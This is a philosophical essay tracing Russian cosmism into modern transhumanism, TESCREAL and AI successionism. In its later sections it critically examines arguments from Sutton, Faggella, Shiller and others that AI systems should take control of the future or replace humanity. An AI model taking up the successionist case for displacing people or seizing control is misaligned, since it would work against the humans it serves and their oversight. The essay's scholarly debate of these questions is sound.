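In 2010, Prisco and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived the word "cosmism" as the name for a new philosophy. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) writes that he chose it "basically for lack of a better one", because "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity and "futurism" was too broad. He covers the Russians in a few lines, mostly quoted from Wikipedia, and also mentions Hugo de Garis's use of "Cosmist" for people who favour building superintelligent machines. He says he largely ignores what earlier users of the word meant.

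Neither man had looked closely into the word's history. Goertzel dates it to the mid-1800s, while Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, says Tsiolkovsky and others introduced it around 1900. Goertzel says the basic theme of the book came to him between six and nine years old, from science-fiction novels and books about Asian history and the Buddha.

Goertzel had one close Soviet connection, Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist who had moved from the Soviet Union to the United States. They worked together and discussed immortality in the late 1990s, and Goertzel dedicated the manifesto to him. He considered Turchin a thorough cosmist in attitude, though they never explicitly discussed cosmism. But Turchin had ended his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) by doubting that resurrection was possible or necessary. He wrote that people, like the apes they came from, "are not worth resurrection".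 Turchin left some room for hope, but Goertzel can't have got Fedorov's idea of a duty to the dead from him.

The manifesto opens with "Ten Cosmist Convictions", which Goertzel adapted from a list by Prisco, and continues with 27 principles of Goertzel's own. Its main ideas compare with those of the Russian cosmists as follows.

| Idea in the manifesto | Closest Russian idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
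| Intelligent life will spread to the stars | Fedorov's homes for the resurrected, Tsiolkovsky's settlement of space | Science fiction, which Goertzel credits, had made the idea familiar |
| Intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos | Fedorov's regulation of nature, extended to the universe | The direction is open, with no common task |
| Science will resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future" | Fedorov's active resurrection | It makes copies, and nobody owes it to the dead |
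| Everything has some form of awareness | Tsiolkovsky's panpsychism | Goertzel quotes the American philosopher Charles Peirce |
| People will upload their minds and merge with AI | None | Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky wanted improved living bodies |
| Some uploaded people will live in virtual worlds | None | The Russians wanted to transform the physical universe |

Goertzel's panpsychism resembles Tsiolkovsky's, but the two men drew different conclusions about how to treat other beings. Goertzel reasons that if everything has a little sentience, caring for other beings is essential to progress beyond humanity, and he wants joy, growth and choice for all of them. Tsiolkovsky, by contrast, proposed emptying planets of their animals.

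The convictions all use the word "will", as in "We will spread to the stars". Prisco explained that this means "we want to do this", not that it is inevitable. He therefore presents the future as something people want, whereas Fedorov saw it as a duty and Tsiolkovsky often saw it as a destiny. Prisco does not have to show that people owe this future to anyone or that it will happen, but he gives people who do not want it no reason to join.

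Prisco is the best candidate for direct borrowing. In *Knocking on Heaven's Door* he calls Russian cosmism one of his main inspirations and counts himself among Fedorov's followers. He believes, as Fedorov did, that science will resurrect everyone who ever lived. However, he can't read Russian, and the two introductions he recommends, a 2011 film by George Carey and Young's 2012 book, both came out after the ten convictions. He may have learned of universal resurrection from earlier accounts of Fedorov, or he may have already held the belief and found support for it in Fedorov's ideas.

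Prisco replaced Fedorov's method with a hope that future scientists will recover the dead by scanning the past itself, perhaps using undiscovered quantum physics. This may take thousands of years, but he sees no need to hurry, because the dead will not experience the wait. Tsiolkovsky made the same point about his atoms. This is comforting for someone who expects to be resurrected, but Fedorov addressed the people who must do the resurrecting, and for them a delay of thousands of years would be a long failure to meet their obligation to the dead.

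### Did cosmism reach California through Esalen?

In *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley* (2018), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff claims that American transhumanists got their faith that technology could defeat death from Soviet cosmists. He writes that the cosmists met American scientists, spiritualists and future technology investors in the 1980s at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in Big Sur, California. The meetings were supposed to reduce the danger of nuclear war, but according to Rushkoff, the visitors' talk of reassembling the dead atom by atom, moving minds into robots and colonising space soon mattered more than geopolitics.

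The exchange programme certainly existed. Rushkoff bases his account of what people said there on interviews with some of the participants. He writes that he has not seen the story documented elsewhere, and his article names no Soviet cosmist, no American who changed their mind and no particular meeting. Interviews can be good evidence, but these were about conversations some thirty years earlier. Programmes, guest lists or letters from the time could confirm that visitors discussed Fedorov, and an early transhumanist's notes could show that the discussion mattered.

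*The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism* (Genovese, 2026) gives more detail on Esalen's contact with Russian thought, mostly from Jeffrey Kripal's history of the institute. Michael Murphy, one of Esalen's founders, travelled to the Soviet Union in 1971, where researchers told him about Russian religious philosophy. He was particularly interested in Solovyov's idea of a resurrection of the flesh, and he later helped sponsor a small series of Russian philosophical and theological works in English. This is good evidence that Russian thought reached Esalen. But Solovyov had serious reservations about Fedorov's project, and publishing a philosopher in English does not show that investors read him.

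Murphy also found that Soviet scientists were studying subjects that already interested his colleagues. Soviet researchers wrote of "maximum performance" and "distant bioinformation interactions", while Americans wrote of "peak experience" and "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see faraway places with the mind. Both groups had developed these interests before they exchanged ideas, so the similarity arose partly independently.

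The dates are a bigger problem for Rushkoff. The formal exchange programme began in the early 1980s, when Americans already had every main idea he attributes to it. Ettinger had proposed freezing the dead in 1964. In 1971 the biologist George Martin suggested preserving brains until their information could be transferred to computers. Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded Alcor, now the best-known cryonics organisation, in 1972. The physicist Gerard O'Neill published his plan for space colonies in 1974.

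Genovese lists Alcor, O'Neill's plan and the founding of the US National Institute on Aging in 1974 as following the exchange, but all three came before it. He could answer that Murphy's trip in 1971 had already begun to spread cosmism. But the trip came too late to influence Ettinger, and Genovese shows no contact between Murphy and the Chamberlains or O'Neill. He does explain how Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs, came to campaign for space migration and longer life. Leary read O'Neill in federal prison in 1975–76, which is enough to explain his conversion without a Soviet source.

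A few Americans could have read Fedorov even earlier, because two English anthologies of Russian thought published in 1965 included short selections from him. Someone at Esalen may also have heard of him from a Soviet guest and been impressed. If so, Rushkoff has partly explained how certain individuals came to their beliefs, but not how American transhumanism began.

### Dark cosmism

Genovese uses the term "dark cosmism" for a hidden strand of cosmist thought that he believes drives much of today's technological capitalism. In his account, American billionaires have turned Fedorov's project, which was meant for everybody, into private rockets, floating settlements outside government control and bunkers in New Zealand. He calls their view of the universe "enchanted" because they assume the universe consists of information that naturally organises itself into intelligence. On this view, human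 bodies are only the current hardware for intelligence, and technology speeds up a process that is already under way.

Genovese's example of blood transfusion shows both the contrast he is drawing and the weakness of his history. Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik philosopher, hoped that "comradely exchanges" of blood between young and old would rejuvenate people and unite them physically. He underwent eleven transfusions and founded a Soviet institute for blood transfusion in 1926. Two years later he exchanged blood with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis. The student recovered, but Bogdanov died. In the 2010s an American company, Ambrosia, charged customers $8,000 to $12,000 for infusions from young donors.

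Genovese calls Ambrosia's sale of young blood an inversion of Bogdanov's mutual exchange. But Ambrosia can be explained without Bogdanov. The American interest in young blood came from experiments that joined the circulations of old and young mice. These experiments go back to the 1950s, and a series at Stanford in the 2000s revived interest in them.

Some of Genovese's political comparisons also show resemblance rather than borrowing. He notes that Nick Land, a British philosopher who wants corporate rule instead of democracy, proposes that a wealthy elite breed for higher intelligence. Tsiolkovsky's selective breeding was similar in some ways, but the idea was common among eugenicists, and Land could have got it from them. Genovese has better evidence of influence within Russia. The historian Lev Gumilyov used Vernadsky's work in a theory that cosmic energy gives some peoples the drive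 to conquer others, and Gumilyov influenced the nationalist Alexander Dugin. But this influence belongs to the history of Russian nationalism, whose supporters mostly oppose transhumanism.

Genovese does not claim a direct connection between Fedorov and American capitalists, and he writes that documenting the transmission of cosmist ideas "may prove impossible". Yet he also says that American cosmism does not seem to be a case of "multiple discovery", in which people reach the same idea separately. He can't reasonably rule out multiple discovery without evidence of transmission, especially when the American ideas have known American sources. The e-flux editors made a more defensible comparison when they wrote that cosmism might remind readers of similarly vast visions from Silicon Valley.

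### The "C" in TESCREAL

Cosmism also appears in a recent argument about the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they consider the ideology behind this work. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap and have roots in eugenics, and that their promise of utopia encourages a dangerous race to build AGI.

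The "C" in TESCREAL stands for modern cosmism rather than its Russian ancestor. Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper dates modern cosmism to Goertzel's 2010 manifesto and lists Goertzel as its representative. Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to 19th-century Russian cosmism and 20th-century eugenics.

Transhumanism has eugenic roots independent of the Russian cosmists. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He had already supported eugenics for decades when his essay on transhumanism came out, two years before his presidency began. Globaia mistakenly writes that he developed transhumanism while president. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a "second wave" of eugenics, in which individuals choose improvements that states once imposed. Tsiolkovsky's plans for sterilisation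 were far harsher than anything in Huxley's essay, but there is no sign that they influenced transhumanists.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see what both sides of Silicon Valley's arguments about AI take for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will transform the future and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about policy but both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the acronym's seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but have no interest in settling space.

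Brennan also calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism", an earlier transhumanist movement that wanted to settle space and create new kinds of minds. This is roughly true of the ten convictions, though Goertzel's panpsychism and his belief in a probable universal mind go further. It is not true of Fedorov, a devout librarian whose first concern was resurrecting the dead, and readers who take the "cosmism" in TESCREAL to mean his ideas will misunderstand what Gebru and Torres are criticizing.

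The movements do share people, which supports Gebru and Torres's decision to group them. In 2010 Goertzel was a board member and former chairman of Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, and a former director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI. He described cosmism, transhumanism and singularitarianism as parts of one emerging network of ideas. The bundle therefore describes Goertzel quite well, but his example is weaker evidence that it describes people who joined one of the other movements and had never heard of him.

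Another reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their attack on utopian hopes to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle 20th century. A belief with religious or eugenicist origins may still be true, so critics must also show what is wrong with it now.

### Who should live, and in what body

Transhumanism and cosmism differ more than the claims of ancestry suggest. Most transhumanists who want longer lives want them for the living and those yet to be born, whereas Fedorov objected to any immortality that left out the dead. New Lines Magazine contrasts his motto, "with everyone and for everyone", with Silicon Valley, which it says has so far put the immortality of a few rich people first.

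Transhumanists have a fair answer to the complaint about wealth, because new treatments often start out expensive and become cheap. HIV drugs cost over $10,000 a year per patient in 2000, and poor countries now pay less than $100. A treatment for ageing might follow the same course. But a lower price would not help someone who died in 1800, so Fedorov's objection remains. To answer it, a transhumanist would have to share Prisco's hope of universal resurrection or argue that the living do not owe the dead resurrection. Most would probably choose the second, with good reason, because Fedorov's argument from debt is weak.

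Transhumanists also usually begin from individual choice. In the declaration it adopted in 2009, Humanity+ favours wide personal choice about enhancement, life extension and cryonics. Under the ten convictions, "those who choose" uploading will have an indefinite lifespan. The Biocosmists replaced Fedorov's duty with a right in the 1920s, and Young considers them closer forerunners of today's technological immortalists than the cosmists as a whole. The resemblance does not show influence, because Ettinger and the others did not need the Biocosmists as a source.

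Someone who believes in choice can easily respect a person who would rather die at eighty, but universal resurrection is harder to justify because Prisco would have to presume the consent of the dead, as doctors do when they revive an unconscious patient. But doctors can often learn what their patient wanted, and the patient wakes among familiar people. Someone who died in the Bronze Age would wake among strangers, in a world nobody could have described to her.

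Fedorov wanted to rebuild living bodies and give them new organs. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* mentions a proposal by his follower Gorsky to re-engineer people into worm-like creatures that could survive in deep space. Both men's plans kept people in bodies, whereas mind uploading would scan a person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model might have all the person's memories and habits, whether the original was dead or still alive. If the original was still alive, the model would plainly be a second individual.

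Many transhumanists reply that a person is a pattern of information, and that whatever continues the pattern continues the person. This would remove Fedorov's difficulty about atoms, but he could not easily have accepted it because he rejected memory as a substitute for the dead. Tsiolkovsky thought that strong feeling needs animal-like chemistry, so he would have expected an upload on present-day hardware to feel very little. The visitors to Esalen whom Rushkoff describes supposedly promised to move people's minds into robots, an idea that came from neither man.

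### Duties to the past and to the future

Longtermism, the "L" in the acronym, is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Jonathan Ratcliffe compares it with Fedorov's project in his essay for The Latecomer. Fedorov and the longtermists both believe that people now living are not the only ones who matter, but Fedorov focuses on the dead, while longtermists focus mostly on people not yet born.

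Longtermists emphasise the future because of how many people may live in it. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If the population stayed at eight billion and everyone lived for eighty years, a hundred million people would be born each year, and future people would outnumber past ones after about 1,200 years. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* (2022) Ratcliffe discusses, writes that a civilisation that is twice as large or lasts twice as long is "twice as good", provided that it flourishes.

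Fedorov, who expected births to end, would have rejected this calculation. He could say that the dead, unlike the unborn, have lost something, which is a serious reason to treat the two groups differently. But it does not justify ignoring the future, because many people will be born whatever anyone decides, and they can suffer from a ruined climate or a war as much as anyone.

MacAskill is also less certain than Fedorov about what humanity should aim for. He fears "value lock-in", in which one set of values rules the world for an extremely long time. He puts the chance that this eventually happens above 80 per cent, though Ratcliffe complains that MacAskill doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries reflecting before it takes irreversible steps such as settling other stars. Fedorov was already sure of the goal and wanted everyone to start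 work on it. Ratcliffe suggests that MacAskill might regard Fedorov's common task as the kind of value to avoid locking in.

He probably would, particularly because Fedorov's world would have no new generations, and children disagreeing with their parents is one of the main ways values change. But his world would begin with more moral disagreement than any society has had to manage, because Roman senators, medieval monks, Aztec priests and Soviet engineers would all be alive at once, and all immortal. Values would be locked in only if everyone accepted the common task, as Fedorov expected.

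## Should humans give way to more perfect minds?

Successionists believe it would be acceptable or good for more capable minds to take humanity's place. Tsiolkovsky imagined these minds coming from older planets, while most successionists today expect people to build them. The essay *Alignment and succession* credits the word "successionism" to the AI researcher Andrew Critch and distinguishes two versions. Control successionists think AI systems should steer the future instead of humans. Experiential successionists think a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be better than one with humans in it. Someone can accept the first view without the second, because people could live long, comfortable lives under AI rule.

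### The argument in four premises

The argument for succession needs at least four premises:

1. The worth of a being depends on how perfect it is.
2. Humanity's successors would be more perfect than humans.
3. A world is better if more perfect beings replace less perfect ones.
4. The less perfect beings have no claim that outweighs this improvement.

If all four claims are true, humans should give way once such successors exist. But the argument works only if "perfect" means the same thing throughout. A successor might be far better than people at mathematics without being happier or kinder. Its skill would support the argument only if worth depended on mathematical skill, and few people believe a gifted mathematician's life matters more than a bus driver's.

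The third premise does not follow from the first two. If the worth of different beings adds up, a world with humans and successors contains more worth than a world with the same successors alone. A successionist therefore has to explain why both can't exist. Competition for resources is the obvious reason, but the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so successors who could build in space would lose very little by leaving the planet to us. Someone who judges a world by its average worth doesn't need to appeal to competition, since the existence of less perfect beings lowers the average.

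The fourth premise connects what would be better with what anyone is permitted to do. A surgeon who killed one healthy visitor and used his organs to save five patients would leave more people alive, but most of us think this would be wrong because the visitor has a claim to his own life. A successionist must argue either that humans have no such claim against their successors or that the gain would be large enough to override it.

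### What each cosmist would accept

| Premise | Fedorov | Tsiolkovsky | Vernadsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth depends on perfection | Perfection is the goal, but nobody has to earn a place in it | Yes | Did not rank minds by worth |
| Successors would be more perfect | Yes, if they are the same people, improved | Yes, and they already live on older planets | Expected better thinkers to evolve |
| Replacement makes the world better | No | Yes | Gave no opinion |
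| The less perfect have no overriding claim | No | Yes, because their atoms benefit | Wanted the biosphere rebuilt in humanity's interest |

Tsiolkovsky comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In *Theorems of Life*, he ranked living things by the richness of their feeling, with "the highest descendant of humans" first and present-day humans second. But he accepted the fourth premise only because his theory of atoms led him to think that those who die lose nothing that matters. Near the end of "Cosmic Philosophy", he asked whether his "comforting conclusions" were quite correct, and whether some part of a person's nervous life might remain after death. He decided that science could not accept this, but he was evidently less certain than the passage about the emptied planets suggests.

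Fedorov agreed that people could become far more perfect, but he thought they should not do so at other people's expense. He objected to progress for the same reason. In a passage reproduced in *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he wrote that union "does not absorb but exalts each individual". A successor might surpass a dead farmer in every respect, but it would not be the farmer, and creating it would not help him.

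Fedorov's position allows for superhuman minds that help with the common task, for instance by working out how to rebuild the dead. However, if people waited for an AI to do all the work, they would return to the passive resurrection he criticised, with a machine in place of God.

Vernadsky's writings offer little support for successionism. He based human equality on common descent, and an artificial mind has no ancestors in common with us, so his argument gives no reason to treat it as our equal or to rank it above us.

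### What successionists say today

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession by AIs, or by humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole; researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

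His last reason is the weakest. The most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Intelligence matters more between species, as when humans keep chimpanzees in zoos, so much depends on how large the gap between humans and AI would be. His first reason is also less conclusive than it sounds, because countries without a common government have sometimes agreed to give up a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach, because AI is much more valuable than those chemicals.

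Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Sutton accepts this and says some possible outcomes are bad, but he encourages people to think of it positively. He asks them to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: stars, planets, life and designed beings. Animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change it deliberately.

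The cosmists would have found much of this familiar. Fedorov wanted people to design the bodies they now receive from a blind process, and Tsiolkovsky asked his readers to look at life "from the height of space". But Sutton did not mention any cosmist when he discussed succession with Patel, and he had sources closer to his own field. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). Sutton's contrast fits current AI badly, because engineers design the training process but understand only a little of how the resulting systems reach their answers.

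A person who looks at humanity from the distance of space can see that designed minds would be something new. But she has to use her own values to judge whether they would be an improvement and whether it would be good for them to take humanity's place, and those values might include the survival of her family.

According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks that people have a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. He says they should increase "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively explains as "the spark of life". Spinoza, who used the same word for a thing's power to exist and act, is a more likely source of the term than Tsiolkovsky. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts Faggella among the more moderate successionists because he opposes tormenting or destroying humans, though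 his position still allows a digital species to replace them.

Successionism has attracted some influential people. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium on Faggella's "Worthy Successor" that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending does not mean they agreed with the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recalls a 2015 quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should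 replace us. Musk did not quite say so, since a parent can also succeed through a child without dying. None of these remarks refers to the cosmists.

Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism's appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end human control, but want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines could make human effort irrelevant. Successionism relieves both the conflict and the sadness by presenting the replacement of humans as heroic or inevitable. This may well explain part of its appeal, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Its opponents also have motives, including the wish to survive.

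### When humans become the successors

Suppose a woman replaces failing parts of her brain with artificial ones over fifty years. She becomes much more intelligent, stops ageing, keeps her memories and friends, and could have stopped at any time. If she is still the same person, her claims do not conflict with her successor's, because she herself receives the new life in exchange for the old one. Growing up works the same way, and few adults think that someone wronged the child they used to be.

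A sudden change would be harder to accept. If she woke up with none of her memories or concerns, the new mind might be very happy, but it is hard to see how she would have benefited. No obvious line separates the two cases, because a thousand small changes, each of which she would welcome, could also end in a mind she would have regarded as a stranger.

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that transformation is the more popular hope in Silicon Valley and that journalists overlook it. Many people there reject autonomous AIs that would displace us but would like to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

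The entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* explains that Fedorov criticised technology that improves machines but leaves human nature unchanged and vulnerable. He wanted people to change their bodies until they could fly without apparatus. He would have preferred transforming humans to building better minds alongside them, provided that everyone took part and no one was absorbed into a larger being.

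The moral problem arises because some people would decline to change. Torres considers the "coexistence view", that posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side, totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources, so they would soon die out. This prediction depends on what posthumans would want. People look after retired horses that do no work, and posthumans might look after us. But people have also cleared ancient forests for small profits, and a billionaire doesn't give a stranger a hundred dollars just because he wouldn't miss it. Posthumans would lose very little by leaving the Earth to humans, but they would still need a reason to do so.

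### When strangers replace humans

Successors who are not continuous with any living person could still be our descendants in a looser sense. Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. This view has some merit, since adoptive parents make a child their own partly by choosing to. But they also bring the child up, and the parents and child grow attached to each other. People can choose how to think of an AI, but their choice doesn't affect whether the AI cares about them or has any feelings.

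Patel replied that kinship would not be enough anyway, since nobody would happily hand over the future to the Nazis just because they were human. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as people try to do with their children, without planning every detail of their lives. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. That condition is very hard to meet when the change affects the whole planet, because a few companies could create the successors and everyone else would have to live with them.

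During the conversation, Sutton compared humans to the Neanderthals. Most people outside Africa get about two per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so modern humans partly absorbed the people they replaced. Perhaps this makes the history slightly less sad, but a Neanderthal whose children starved gained nothing from what modern humans later built. People replaced by AIs would be in a similar position, even if the AIs had learned from human books.

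*Alignment and succession* tests the idea of better replacements on a forest, which is simpler than a person. A "Forest Successionist" offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that would provide more of whatever someone likes about it, such as its greenness or its birds. The essay argues that nobody can list everything they value in a forest, still less in love or happiness, so a replacement that scores higher on the list may leave out something important.

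One reader of the essay answered that plastic plants are a poor idea of a better forest. He imagined trees as tall as redwoods with handholds and walkways, glowing mushrooms, plenty of wildlife and no mosquitoes. He would gladly exchange many poorer forests for this one, though not all of them, because he valued variety. This is a good reply to the claim that a replacement must always leave something out, but the comparison with humans is limited because people, unlike trees, mind being replaced.

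The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could exchange it for something somewhat more valuable, because we value that particular thing as well as the amount of value in it. Cohen thought other considerations could outweigh this reason, and it would be perverse to preserve a painful disease because it already exists. But the reason does count against exchanging good human lives for slightly better ones.

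*Eigenism* (2026) states the argument for replacement in utilitarian terms. If digital minds need fewer resources to run than humans, can be copied faster and are easier to keep happy, the same resources could produce more welfare without us. This could be true even if each digital mind were barely happy. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a hundred trillion digital minds with a welfare of only 0.01 each total one trillion. Parfit called the human version of this result the "repugnant conclusion". Replacement would be worse by Tsiolkovsky's formula, which uses average welfare, because the average would fall from 80 to 0.01. He wanted each successor to be better off than the being it replaced.

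*Eigenism* argues that minds carry the most moral weight in a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. New minds come to matter by joining the community, not merely by multiplying. This would rule out the hundred trillion copies. But a lonely person who contributes nothing special still suffers when someone hurts him, and a community made up mostly of AIs might decide that humans no longer bring anything irreplaceable. Fedorov's idea of kinship avoids this danger, because a mother is irreplaceable to her children whatever her talents.

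### Successors who reason but feel nothing

Suppose the successors reason better than any human, run a flourishing science and feel nothing. The argument for succession still applies if perfection means intelligence, but if it means happiness, they have none. Vernadsky's noosphere, understood as a description of a planet, could continue without anyone there to enjoy it. Tsiolkovsky would have rejected such a future, since he thought the universe would be pointless unless "sentient" life filled it.

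His formula is less clear. Unfeeling lives would not count in the average, just as the time an atom spends in rock does not. If human lives are worse than the average in the universe, unfeeling machines would raise that average by eliminating humans. He would surely have rejected this result, and it is another reason to distrust the formula.

Tsiolkovsky thought that the life of a machine is weak, mainly because machines lack the chemical activity that produces feeling in animals. In *Theorems of Life* he noted that people build machines using their large hands and tools, whereas nature builds on a microscopic scale. This limit has largely gone. A modern chip can hold more than a hundred billion transistors, while a mosquito's brain has about 200,000 nerve cells, although a nerve cell is far more complex than a transistor. But machines still lack the chemistry, so by Tsiolkovsky's standards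 a data centre that talked brilliantly would probably feel very little, and replacing people with it would be nearly the same as emptying the planet.

He was not entirely consistent about whether feeling requires an animal's chemistry. In "Cosmic Philosophy" he proposed that earlier ages of the universe had left behind intelligent beings made of matter much finer than hydrogen, and that these beings are perfect too. He based this idea on the ether, which physicists have since given up. Without ordinary atoms, such beings could not have an animal's chemistry. If they can be happy, some other kind of activity must be able to produce happiness, and he gave no reason why the activity in a computer could not.

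Modern panpsychists don't have to agree with him about machines. Panpsychism implies that the matter in a chip has some trace of feeling, but not that the chip as a whole feels anything, just as a sandcastle need not feel anything even if its grains do. A panpsychist needs a further theory of which combinations of matter have experiences as a whole.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed one such theory, integrated information theory. Many people consider it a relative of panpsychism because it implies that some very simple systems have a little experience. According to the theory, a system's experience depends on how far its parts act on one another as a single whole. In an ordinary computer, each component affects only a few others at a time, so the computer as a whole would have almost no experience, even if it ran a perfect simulation of a human brain. This supports Tsiolkovsky's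 verdict, but for a different reason. Under the theory, a machine wired differently could feel a great deal, whatever its chemistry.

Chalmers, who takes panpsychism seriously, reached the opposite conclusion about computers in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagined replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. The person would behave as before and keep saying that colours looked bright. If chips could not support feeling, her experience would either vanish at a single replacement or fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both possibilities very implausible, so he concluded that the finished silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

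Chalmers's argument resembles Tsiolkovsky's argument about removing atoms from a living creature one by one. But Tsiolkovsky could have replied that the mechanism only "informs us" about feeling and does not produce it. On this view, the woman's feelings would fade as the chips took over, but her mechanism would keep reporting them. It is hard to believe that someone could be so wrong about her own experience, but an experiment would not settle the question, because she would say the same thing whether Chalmers or Tsiolkovsky was right.

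The same difficulty applies to any AI that says it is happy. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so they can describe feelings whether or not they have any. A successionist who cares about happiness would need much better evidence than the successors' claims to be happy, and there is no accepted test for whether an AI has feelings.

### Perfection without an upper limit

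If individual perfection has no limit, as Tsiolkovsky believed, whoever replaces humanity will face the same argument for giving way to more perfect beings, and will have no stronger claim against them than humans had. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs, which could make the turnover very fast. If each generation took a year to design a better one, then by this argument no generation should live longer than a year.

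Humanity's successors could avoid having to give way in turn if they improved themselves instead of creating replacements, as Tsiolkovsky's immortal beings might. But if transformation is good enough for them, it should also be good enough for humans where it is possible.

A successionist might also say that a replacement is justified only if it gains more welfare than it loses. Suppose that the successors start with a welfare of 9 units a year, and that the first replacement would add 0.5, the second 0.25, and each later one half as much as the one before. A better being is always possible, but welfare never reaches 10. If each improvement would last for a billion years and each replacement causes a one-time loss of 1,000 units, the first nineteen replacements are justified and the twentieth is not. The replacements would therefore stop, so the lack of an upper limit does not defeat every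 version of the argument. But nineteen generations of extremely happy beings would be replaced first, and the twentieth would survive only because the gain from replacing it would be slightly smaller than the loss.

Setting a threshold would be kinder, because beings above a certain level of happiness or reason could keep their place however much better their potential replacements might be. But the successionist would need a reason to set the threshold above humans and below their successors, other than wanting that result. If the threshold is a life worth living, a great many people already pass it.

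Perfecting minds without limit also requires a measure of perfection that stays sensible at the extremes. *Alignment and succession* criticises people who treat complexity as the source of all value. One mathematical definition equates a pattern's complexity with the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that definition a completely random pattern, such as static on a screen, scores highest, yet nobody would replace a city with static. Tsiolkovsky ranked minds partly by the complexity of their brains, though he noticed that size and complexity don't always go together, and he also cared about happiness. A successionist can likewise avoid the problem by valuing several things, but then it is less certain that the successors would be better in every respect that matters.

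### Late worlds and better fruit

Tsiolkovsky thought the advanced planets spare Earth because worlds that develop late may bear better fruit. This is also a good argument against replacing humanity as soon as something more capable comes along.

The first AI powerful enough to replace us need not be the best one humans could eventually build, or better than what humans might eventually become. Sutton forecasts which beings will gain resources and power, but the ability to gain power is poor evidence of the kindness or happiness that might make a successor worth having. Once humans were gone, nobody could find out what they would have produced.

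As a rough calculation, suppose that successors at a welfare of +9 could replace humans at +1 and would last for a billion years. Waiting a thousand years would lose 8 units of welfare a year, or 8,000 in total. If the wait led to successors at +10, the gain would be about a billion units. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile even if the chance of better successors were one in 100,000.

Waiting is much less attractive if it is dangerous. A one per cent chance that a disaster killed everyone before there were any successors would reduce the expected value of waiting by about 90 million units, and the chance of better successors would then have to be about nine per cent to justify waiting. So Tsiolkovsky's argument supports waiting mainly where humanity is fairly safe.

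A successionist could answer that AI is the fruit Earth has suffered to produce, and that humans have done their part once they have built it. Musk's description of humans as a bootloader for AI suggests something similar. Tsiolkovsky's reasoning does not rule this out, since he expected Earth's fruit to be exceptional. But he left that judgement to beings billions of years ahead of us, who had seen many other worlds. A company has no other worlds to compare with ours, so it would be rash to claim that its latest system was Earth's purpose.

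### The strongest case for giving way

A successionist can drop everything in Tsiolkovsky's plans that involves killing or sterilising anyone. Derek Shiller argued in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, with fairly little sacrifice, they would have a strong reason to let those beings replace them. People alive today could live out their lives and have fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and eight billion people would shrink to a single person after thirty-three generations, or about a thousand years.

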